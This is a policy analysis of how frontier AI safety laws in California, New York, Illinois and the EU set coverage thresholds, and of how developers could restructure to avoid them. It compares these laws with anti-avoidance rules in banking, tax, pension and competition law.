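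A spending test would be harder for unrelated companies to avoid than a revenue test. The joint venture with five equal owners, which could stay an ordinary frontier developer for 22 months under SB 53, would be covered as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion, even if it never sold anything. Three independent companies would have to share a $2.5 billion programme to stay below the threshold, and each would see the others' research. But a company that buys finished weights would avoid the test, because the price of a model isn't spending on research and development.

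Whether a laboratory crosses a spending threshold would also depend on the accounting method. Suppose a laboratory buys 100,000 chips for $3 billion in January 2027, uses them for research for four years and has few other costs. If the law counts cash, the laboratory is far above the threshold in 2027 and far below it from 2028. If the law spreads the cost over the chips' life, it counts $750 million a year and the laboratory never crosses the threshold. Legislators could avoid this by counting what the same computing would cost to rent, which is about $2.2 billion a year at the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed in the earlier cloud example. SB 1047 similarly valued a model's training at average market prices for cloud computing, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

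### A small firm with a dangerous model

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried by the objection that, if dangerous capabilities spread, a firm far behind the frontier might train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that spent $30 million on such a model, perhaps by distilling it from a larger one, would be far below a $1 billion threshold.

They reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. A second company-level regime might work if only a manageable number of firms had such models. Otherwise governments might have to restrict who can possess or use the models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

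The same firm would escape the current state laws, since it is below both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. In the findings of SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, California's legislators accepted that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. The objection therefore applies more to high thresholds in general than to spending tests in particular.

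Model-based rules can be adjusted to a specific danger, though. President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model trained with enough computing that it could reasonably be expected to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. That might have covered a good distilled model. The final version dropped this test and required that training also cost more than $100 million, so a capable model that was cheap to train would have been exempt.

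Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of workshops on defining frontier AI in 2023, thought regulators should start with the model because new capabilities were likely to appear first in the models that took the most computing. They didn't think a compute threshold would be enough by itself. They expected developers to find creative ways to count compute, just as many people break large payments into smaller ones because American banks must report transactions above $10,000.

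They favoured a registry of large models, in which registration could be a condition of legally using, selling or buying one. Such a rule would apply to whoever held the model. The investment company that bought a frontier model without training anything would have to register it or check that the seller had. Neither a revenue test nor a spending test would require this.

Use-based rules also apply to whoever runs a service, whatever that company's history, so the buyer of Character.AI's app will have to comply with California's companion-chatbot law. Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly to what such rules miss and what they cost. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can't detect or fix that, and a rule about use does little about a model the developer never releases.

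Their evidence on cost is HB 1709, a broad Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions materially affected access to jobs, credit or other services. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, since it helps determine who sees the advertisement. This example shows that the bill defined a decision too broadly. It is weaker evidence against narrow use rules, such as one on companion chatbots, which cover fewer businesses and are easier to understand.

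### New York's move from spending to revenue

New York dropped its spending test in March 2026. The original threshold of $100 million in computing was meant to cover only the largest AI companies, according to *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), a statement by one of the bill's sponsors.

New York seems to have made the change to match California, as Governor Hochul had urged, rather than because it had found revenue to be a better measure. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* links the amendments to concerns that developers working nationally would face a patchwork of state rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendments may ease multistate compliance and that the new test places additional obligations on fewer developers.

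The two tests differ most for a laboratory with plenty of money and no sales. The table applies both tests and two federal alternatives to three hypothetical companies.

| Company | New York's original test | New York's revenue test | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year, half of it on training frontier models, and sells nothing | Large developer | Ordinary frontier developer | Covered | Ordinary frontier developer |
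| Manufacturer with $20 billion in revenue that trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $85 million | Not covered | Large frontier developer | Not covered | Ordinary frontier developer |
| Firm with $10 million in revenue that distilled a dangerous model for $8 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

New York's original law counted distilled models as frontier models, but it would not have covered the third company because the company itself hadn't spent $100 million. The distillation clause mainly affected large developers that trained smaller models on their own or their competitors' outputs.

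The FRONTIER Act has a spending test, but it would miss the laboratory in the first row because a large frontier developer under the bill must also have more than $50 million in revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is one such laboratory. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product on sale.

Companies already calculate their revenue, and it gives some idea of whether they can afford to comply. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors can also afford to write a safety framework, and there is little reason to delay a rule about catastrophic risk until the laboratory has customers. If a legislature wanted to cover both the laboratory and the manufacturer, it could impose the heavier duties on any frontier developer that exceeded either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold. Those duties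 may not be justified for the manufacturer, since a company with one modest model is hardly at the frontier.

### Thresholds that the European Commission can change

According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks as technology changes, for example when algorithms or hardware become more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months.

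In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026), the Center for Data Innovation prefers this approach to the fixed American threshold. It cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a threshold meant for a handful of models would soon cover far more. The EU act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises with the frontier. The organisation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a similar definition and update it regularly. The advice is sensible for preventing overreach, but a standard that keeps rising would eventually stop covering an old model that was still dangerous.

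The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, test results and the number of registered users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

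This makes restructuring around the compute count much less reliable. If a developer distilled a capable model with 3 × 10^24 operations, or continued another company's training, the model could still be designated because of its capabilities. But the power only classifies models, and doesn't settle who the provider is when a company buys finished weights.

### Designation under the Digital Markets Act

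The Commission has more experience of designation under the Digital Markets Act, which also presumes that a service is important once it passes numerical thresholds. In September 2023 it designated 22 services belonging to six companies. Nearly all of these services had passed the thresholds, but the Commission didn't designate every service that passed. It accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser weren't important gateways between businesses and customers, and after a five-month investigation it also left out Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service.

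By contrast, the Commission designated Apple's iPadOS even though it had slightly too few consumers to meet the threshold. It had eleven times the required number of business users, both groups were locked in to the system, and the number of consumers was likely to grow. The investigation took nearly eight months.

The numerical thresholds therefore decided most cases, and officials used their discretion on a few near the line. That is a reasonable approach for AI, with two reservations. Apple's product was on public sale and the Commission already knew a lot about it, while a laboratory can keep a capable model to itself. Eight months is also a long time in AI, and a developer may have replaced the model before the decision arrives. The AI Act doesn't require the same kind of market investigation, so a designation could be faster, but that would depend on how much the AI Office could find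 out.

User numbers aren't a simple substitute for discretion either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the EU's Digital Services Act as an example of a threshold based on impact. The act puts heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, had about 83 million but said that only about 31 million counted, because the act covers goods from outside sellers and not Zalando's own. In September 2025 the EU General Court ruled against the company, which couldn't show which visitors had seen only its own goods. An AI developer might similarly argue that some users don't count if partners offered its model under several brands.

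### California's annual review

California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions but not adopt them, and it must send the legislature its first report by 1 January 2027. The department invited comments until 1 June 2026 and may publish them with the commenters' names (*Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). It must aim for simple definitions and consider whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also follow any federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of California's law, so if the FRONTIER Act passed, its spending test would become a strong candidate.

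These criteria favour different triggers. Compute does fairly well on advance notice and outside verification. Revenue is easy to check for a listed company, which publishes it, but outsiders can't easily tell whose revenue counts when control depends on private contracts. New York will learn something about who controls developers from the disclosure statements that large frontier developers must file. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires privately held developers to list everyone who owns at least 5% or did in the past five years. But a laboratory that claims to be small doesn't have to file a statement.

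A spending test is harder to verify than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. A listed company publishes its total research budget but not the share spent on general-purpose models, and a private laboratory may publish nothing, so the state would need the power to demand accounts. A capability test is easier to verify because outsiders can test a released model, but the developer can't know the result before training it.

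The legislature may not adopt even a good recommendation. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* doubts whether the department can persuade lawmakers, who had already removed from the bill the Attorney General's power to adjust who was covered. *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), a guide by Scott Singer and colleagues to carrying out SB 53, describes which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It recommends letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. If the state also applied that principle to coverage, a company that had trained a large model and considered itself exempt would have to show its figures to an official.

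The department has a reason to reconsider the revenue test. Its task is to make sure the definition covers "well-resourced" developers, and a laboratory with $3 billion from investors is well-resourced even if it has never earned revenue.

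## Clauses that look through corporate form

Even a well-chosen trigger has to apply to some legal person, and a company can rearrange its legal entities. To counter this, banking, competition, pension and tax law have for decades had clauses that let a regulator or court ignore the arrangement, or at least require the company to report it. These clauses have had mixed results, and the frontier AI laws contain only a few of them.

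### Supervising a group as one company

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company and a main bank in Luxembourg, another main bank in the Cayman Islands, and ran much of its business from London. No regulator was responsible for the whole group, and until 1987 the two banks had different auditors. Regulators in several countries closed BCCI in July 1991 after an investigation found enormous fraud. Later that year Congress generally barred foreign banks from opening new American offices unless they were subject to "comprehensive supervision or regulation on a consolidated basis" at home.

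Consolidated supervision works mainly by applying rules to a corporate group's combined accounts. An American bank holding company sends the Federal Reserve one set of accounts for itself and every company it controls. The Federal Reserve sets capital requirements for the total, can examine the subsidiaries, and expects the parent to support a failing bank. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and a vehicle it controls has another $20 billion. At 8%, the group needs $9.6 billion of capital instead of $8 billion, so moving loans into the vehicle doesn't lower the requirement. The method fails if the vehicle doesn't count as controlled, which is how banks kept the conduits out of the total before 2010.

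A similar rule for AI would add up a group's training compute, which the state laws don't do. If two subsidiaries of one parent each used 6 × 10^25 operations to train the same model, the group's total would be 1.2 × 10^26. The group would then need one safety framework covering whichever companies hold the weights, run the training or employ the safety staff.

Which companies count as part of the group would still depend on the definition of control. Dean Ball, who co-wrote an argument for entity-based rules, used much the same test as US bank law in a draft federal statute. Under his draft, an owner has control if it holds at least 25% of the votes or has "a controlling influence". An investor with 49% of a laboratory's votes would automatically be an affiliate. Four owners with 25% each would all be affiliates of their joint venture, but five with 20% each would not be unless a regulator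 could show a controlling influence.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies New York's definition of a person, which includes a "group of persons acting in concert" and so can reach those five owners. If a court treated them as one person that initiated the training, that person's revenue would presumably be the sum of theirs. With $10 billion each, the group would be a large frontier developer from the first day. No court has yet read the definition this way, and doing so would require proof that the owners coordinated.

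Company B, the firm that continued another company's training, also has a weaker argument in Illinois that the computing has to be its own. California's definition of a frontier developer includes the words "has used, or intends to use", which help B make that argument. Illinois's definition lacks those words and covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original run.

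### Making affiliates pay

California's *SB 1047*, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed in 2024, would have instructed courts to "disregard corporate formalities and impose joint and several liability on affiliated entities". Joint and several liability would have let the state collect the full amount owed from any one of the companies.

A court could look through the corporate form only if it concluded that the affiliates, when they developed their corporate structure, took steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability". It would also have to conclude that, because of those steps, the structure would make it harder to recover penalties or damages, or to obtain an injunction.

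Suppose a group trains a model for $400 million through a subsidiary with $2 million in assets, while a sister company holds the cash. A first violation that harmed somebody could bring a penalty of up to $40 million. The state could easily show that the structure would frustrate recovery, but it would have more trouble with the first condition if the group had set up the subsidiary years earlier for tax reasons.

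The clause would have determined who paid for a violation, but it would not have changed who counted as a developer. It applied "for purposes of effectuating the intent of this section", meaning the bill's enforcement section. Two companies that divided a training run so that neither was a developer would have committed no violation, so neither would have owed anything.

The bill already contained a version of the clause in June 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), and the clause remained in the final text. The governor's veto message objected to the bill's focus on the largest models, not to this clause, but SB 53 has no similar clause. In the text that AGORA reproduces, affiliates appear only in the revenue test, and the state can fine only the large frontier developer itself.

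Neither the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) nor the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) has a clause that looks through corporate form. Both versions preserve a developer's right to argue that another person or entity was responsible for a harm. The 2025 version let the Attorney General seek an injunction, but the amended enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties, so it matters more whether the company that owes them can pay.

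Other fields of law impose group liability regardless of motive. European competition law presumes that a parent company has decisive influence over a wholly owned subsidiary, and the Commission can fine the parent for the subsidiary's part in a cartel. Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed *Stop Wall Street Looting Act* would make private equity firms liable when companies they own break the law, for example by paying workers less than they are owed when a plant closes.

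American pension law makes businesses under common control, normally meaning at least 80% ownership, jointly liable for certain pension debts. Two funds managed by the private equity firm Sun Capital bought 70% and 30% of Scott Brass, a metal company, so neither reached 80%. Scott Brass went bankrupt in 2008, owing a pension fund about $4.5 million. The pension fund argued that the two investment funds had formed a partnership that owned the whole company, but a federal appeals court rejected this in 2019. Companies can therefore plan around a group-liability rule with a fixed ownership threshold, just as they can around a revenue test.

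### Ignoring an arrangement made to avoid a rule

The pension fund had also relied on an anti-avoidance clause. If a principal purpose of a transaction is to evade this kind of liability, courts must apply the law "without regard to such transaction". The appeals court held in 2013 that the clause didn't help the pension fund, because ignoring the 70/30 purchase would have left no purchase at all. To impose liability, the court would have had to invent a deal in which one investment fund bought at least 80%.

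The same problem would arise with companies A and B. If a court ignored A's licence to B, B would have no model to regulate. An AI clause would therefore have to specify what the regulator may assume instead, such as that the two companies are one developer.

Canada's general anti-avoidance rule, part of its income tax law since 1988, lets the authorities look through corporate form. Where it applies, they set a person's tax "as is reasonable in the circumstances in order to deny a tax benefit". In 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada applied the rule to a dispute about control. Canadian law restricts a company's use of old tax losses once somebody acquires control of it, which normally means a majority of the votes. A company called Deans Knight had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. An investor called Matco found it a new business that could use them and obtained by contract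 much of the influence of a controlling owner, but never held a majority of the votes. The court ruled by seven to one that the arrangement defeated the purpose of the restriction, and Deans Knight lost the deductions it had claimed.

If an investor held 49% of a laboratory and could veto its training runs, a court with a similar rule wouldn't need to decide whether the veto was "control". It could ask whether the contract gave the investor the kind of power that the affiliate rule was meant to attach duties to.

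Australia offers some evidence that such rules change behaviour. In 2015 it extended its general anti-avoidance rule to large multinationals that sold to Australians from abroad while their local staff did much of the work. The tax office later reported that more than 40 companies had changed or were changing their structures, and that this would add about A$7 billion a year to the sales booked in Australia. These are the tax office's own figures, and the A$7 billion is sales, not tax paid. Google and Facebook were among the companies that began recording local advertising sales in Australia. The extension described a known structure that a few dozen companies used, which made it easier to enforce than a wholly general rule; frontier AI developers are a similarly small group.

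Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get under the size thresholds, and lets the Commission designate the company as a gatekeeper anyway. It also bars companies already designated from undermining their duties by contractual, commercial, technical or other means. The act separately defines an undertaking to include every company in a group linked by control, so Apple could not have escaped the act by moving its app stores into a new subsidiary.

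Enforcement so far provides little evidence about the ban on splitting. The Commission rejected Apple's claim to have five app stores by interpreting the definition of an app store, so it did not have to show that Apple had split anything. In its first fines under the act, in April 2025, it fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users either accept combined use of their data or pay. Both cases concerned the duties of companies that the Commission had already designated.

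The Dodd-Frank Act has several anti-evasion provisions, which work differently from each other:

- **Swap definitions.** Congress told the CFTC to widen its definitions to include transactions and entities "structured to evade" the act. Under the resulting rule, a contract that somebody has wilfully structured to evade the law counts as a swap, whatever its label.
- **Foreign activity.** Another CFTC rule prohibits conducting business abroad, including "structuring entities", to evade the swap rules wilfully.
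- **Bank trading.** Regulators can order a bank to end an investment or activity that "functions as an evasion" of the limits on trading for its own profit. The wording concerns effect, so regulators need less proof of intent.
- **Large financial companies.** A council of regulators can, by a two-thirds vote, place a company's financial activities under the Federal Reserve if it "is organized or operates in such a manner as to evade" the act.

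Regulators have made little use of these clauses. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, all under its ordinary power, and none was still under supervision by the end of 2018. The CFTC's rule against evasion abroad was already in force when American banks deleted the guarantees from their London affiliates' swaps. The agency responded with new guidance and proposed rules, but apparently brought no evasion case. In March 2023 it brought what seems to have been its first charge under the rule, alleging that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had told valuable American customers to disguise their location and open accounts through shell companies. Binance settled all the charges in the case for $2.7 billion.

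The swap banks changed their contracts openly, while Binance allegedly hid what it was doing. A clause that requires wilful evasion seems to work mainly against companies that also deceive someone, and those companies are often already breaking other rules.

### Duties that pass to a buyer

Under a successor rule, whoever acquires a business or product also acquires the duties attached to it. This is simpler than an anti-avoidance clause because nobody has to prove a motive.

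The General Motors case shows how this can work for a product that the buyer didn't make. When New GM bought the business in 2009, in a sale financed by the US government, it agreed by contract to meet the recall and reporting duties for cars the old company had built. In 2014 it recalled about 2.6 million cars with a faulty ignition switch, many of them from before the sale, and paid a $35 million penalty for reporting the defect late. In 2012 Congress provided by statute that a manufacturer's bankruptcy filing "does not negate" its recall duties.

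Under European competition law, a buyer can be liable for an acquired company's conduct even when no contract makes it liable. Several companies had bought members of a Finnish asphalt cartel, dissolved them and carried on their business. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that the buyers were liable for the damage the cartel had caused, because companies could otherwise escape liability by reorganising.

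New York repealed its clause on transferred models before the clause took effect. A replacement could treat the buyer as having the seller's size as well as its duties. If a large developer sold a model to a company formed the day before, the buyer would then have a large developer's duties for that model.

### What the state gets to know

New York's amended law has the most detailed ownership rule of the three states. A large frontier developer must file the disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Cooley found no equivalent in California's law.

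The statement lists the developer's names, addresses and contacts. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the ownership threshold is 5% and covers owners from the past five years. If the developer's owner or ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50% and only current owners count. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The new office can fine the developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information, and must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

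Suppose the founders of a private laboratory own 40%, a cloud company 27% and an investment fund 9%, and hundreds of employees own the rest in small stakes. The statement would name the founders, the cloud company and the fund. It wouldn't show any contract that let the cloud company veto training runs or gave it a licence to every model, because the law requires the laboratory to disclose its owners, not its contracts. If the cloud company cut its stake to 4%, it would stay in the statement as a former owner for five years. If the laboratory later listed its shares on a stock exchange, the statement might name no owners unless the office asked for more.

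Beneficial ownership filings also depend on the filer's honesty. BCCI secretly bought First American, a Washington bank group, through front shareholders, despite assurances to the Federal Reserve that it wouldn't control the bank.

Another weakness is that a developer that sells a model has to renew its statement but doesn't have to tell the office before the sale or wait for an answer. Under bank law, by contrast, anyone who wants control of an insured American bank must give 60 days' notice, and the regulator can refuse. The Digital Markets Act is less strict than bank law. Under Article 14, a gatekeeper must inform the Commission of a planned merger in the digital sector before carrying it out, whether or not merger law requires a filing, but it doesn't need approval under that article.

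Requiring notice but not approval suits AI better, because avoiding delay is developers' strongest reason to restructure. A developer would have to notify the office 30 days before moving a model, a training programme or the safety staff to another company. Since the move wouldn't need approval, the rule wouldn't hold up releases, but the state would have time to ask why the developer was making it.

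Illinois's yearly audit could reveal more about how a group works. The auditor's review of internal controls must cover employees and contractors and assess whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety commitments. If a parent employed the safety team and a subsidiary trained the model, a competent auditor would have to ask how the subsidiary directed people it didn't employ.

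Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also notes that a developer risks penalties if it departs from its own published framework. A developer whose framework promised that its parent's safety board would review every model could breach that promise by moving a model out of the group.

The audit has limits that matter for restructuring. It covers compliance with only one section of the act, which includes the framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The ownership statement is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check it. Even when officials ask for the auditor's report, the developer can redact it to protect trade secrets. The ban on financial ties applies to the developer and the auditor but doesn't mention their affiliates. Read literally, it might allow a sister company to do the audit, though the independence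 requirement should rule that out. Most importantly, only a large frontier developer has to hire an auditor, so the act doesn't require an audit of a company's claim that it isn't one.

### Four objections

Companies have a fair complaint about vague clauses. If a regulator can disregard any arrangement it finds abusive, two universities and a start-up that want to share a training run may need expensive legal advice, or may drop the idea. Penalties also require fair notice of what the law forbids. Britain's general anti-abuse rule for tax limits the risk by applying only to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". When the CFTC adopted its swap rule, it said it expected companies with legitimate business purposes to weigh regulatory costs. An AI regulator could add a list of safe arrangements and answer questions in advance. It could also use the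 clause only to decide who has to publish and report, with no fine for past conduct, so that a developer classified by mistake would only have to produce a few documents.

Purpose is hard to prove, since most restructuring also has some commercial reason. Legislators can shift the burden of proof by naming facts that create a presumption. The Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse (2026) describes a bill aimed at the "Texas Two-Step", in which a company splits in two, leaves its legal liabilities in one half and puts that half into bankruptcy. Courts would presume bad faith if a bankruptcy appeared to follow this pattern. For four years after such a split, the bill would also stop the bankrupt company's affiliates from using its bankruptcy to block lawsuits against themselves.

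An AI law could presume avoidance if a developer dropped into a less regulated class within a year of a reorganisation while the same people continued to train the same models. The developer could rebut this with evidence of its reasons for reorganising. Some honest reorganisations would fit the pattern, so the regulator should question the developer before penalising it.

Courts start from the principle that each company is responsible only for itself, and some states have been strengthening it. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024) explains that Louisiana judges used to disregard the boundary between affiliates based on a list of factors, many of them ordinary features of corporate groups. A 2024 act allowed this only on the grounds that would let judges hold a human owner liable. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly would protect owners from government claims unless a statute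 expressly made them liable or the government could show complete control and a fraud or similar unlawful act.

Both measures restrict what judges may do on their own initiative, but a legislature can still write the liability into a statute. The Louisiana act doesn't affect laws that permit or require officials to consolidate a group (BillTrack50, 2024). A state that wants to look through an AI company's corporate form therefore has to enact an explicit clause. SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally is a poor substitute.

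The last objection is that regulators lack the staff to investigate corporate groups, and the rare use of the Dodd-Frank powers supports it. New York is better placed than most. Its Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers and reviews changes of control at New York insurers, where the law presumes that anyone with at least 10% of the votes has control. Developers also have to pay for the new office. If it cost $6 million a year and 12 developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $500,000. If four restructured to escape the law, the other eight would pay $750,000 each. Those eight would have a reason to complain, and they could see who was missing because the office publishes the list of filers. California doesn't charge developers such a fee or publish such a list.

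### The six moves compared

The table applies the existing rules to the six moves and then adds a clause that no AI law contains. This clause would let the regulator treat the participants in an arrangement as one developer and add up their compute and revenue if lighter regulation was one of the arrangement's main purposes. The judgements are interpretations of the laws' wording, since no court has decided any of these questions.

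The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes California's law as explicitly framed to apply beyond state borders. The enacted text has no clause saying so, so a court would probably still start with the presumption against applying it outside the state. In practice, a company that sells nationally gains little by moving within the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as a de facto national standard for that reason.

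| Move | California | New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | With the invented clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the model in a controlled subsidiary | Resisted: the group's revenue counts, though only the subsidiary owes the fines | Resisted: the same test applies, and a large developer must also name its main owners | Resisted: the subsidiary is a provider, and its size doesn't matter | Resisted: the parent would also have duties |
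| Divide training between two companies | Uncertain: neither may have used 10^26 operations itself | Resisted if they planned it together, because they can count as one person | Mostly resisted: the first company usually passes 10^25 alone, though the second may not be a provider | Resisted if they planned it; not if the second used a public model |
| Sell finished weights to a company that trains nothing | Not resisted: the buyer has trained nothing | Not resisted: a large seller must update its ownership statement, but the buyer doesn't become a developer | Uncertain: the buyer markets a model it didn't develop | Uncertain: a real sale usually has other purposes |
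| Train in a joint venture that no owner controls | Not resisted: the owners' revenue doesn't count, so the venture has only light duties | Uncertain: the owners may be a group acting in concert | Resisted: there is no revenue test, and the venture or its coordinator is the provider | Uncertain: sharing costs is a genuine reason |
| Move the company or its training elsewhere | Uncertain: the law is silent on territory | Resisted in New York while customers, developers or servers remain there; less certain in Illinois, where only the filing duty names the state | Resisted if the model is on the EU market; uncertain if the company uses it only internally | Not resisted if the company really leaves, since it has changed the activity |
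| Rent the computers | Resisted in law: duties fall on whoever trains; weak in practice, because no cloud company reports the total | The same as in California | Resisted: the provider must count all the compute and notify the Commission | Resisted in law, but the clause wouldn't help the state find a hidden run |
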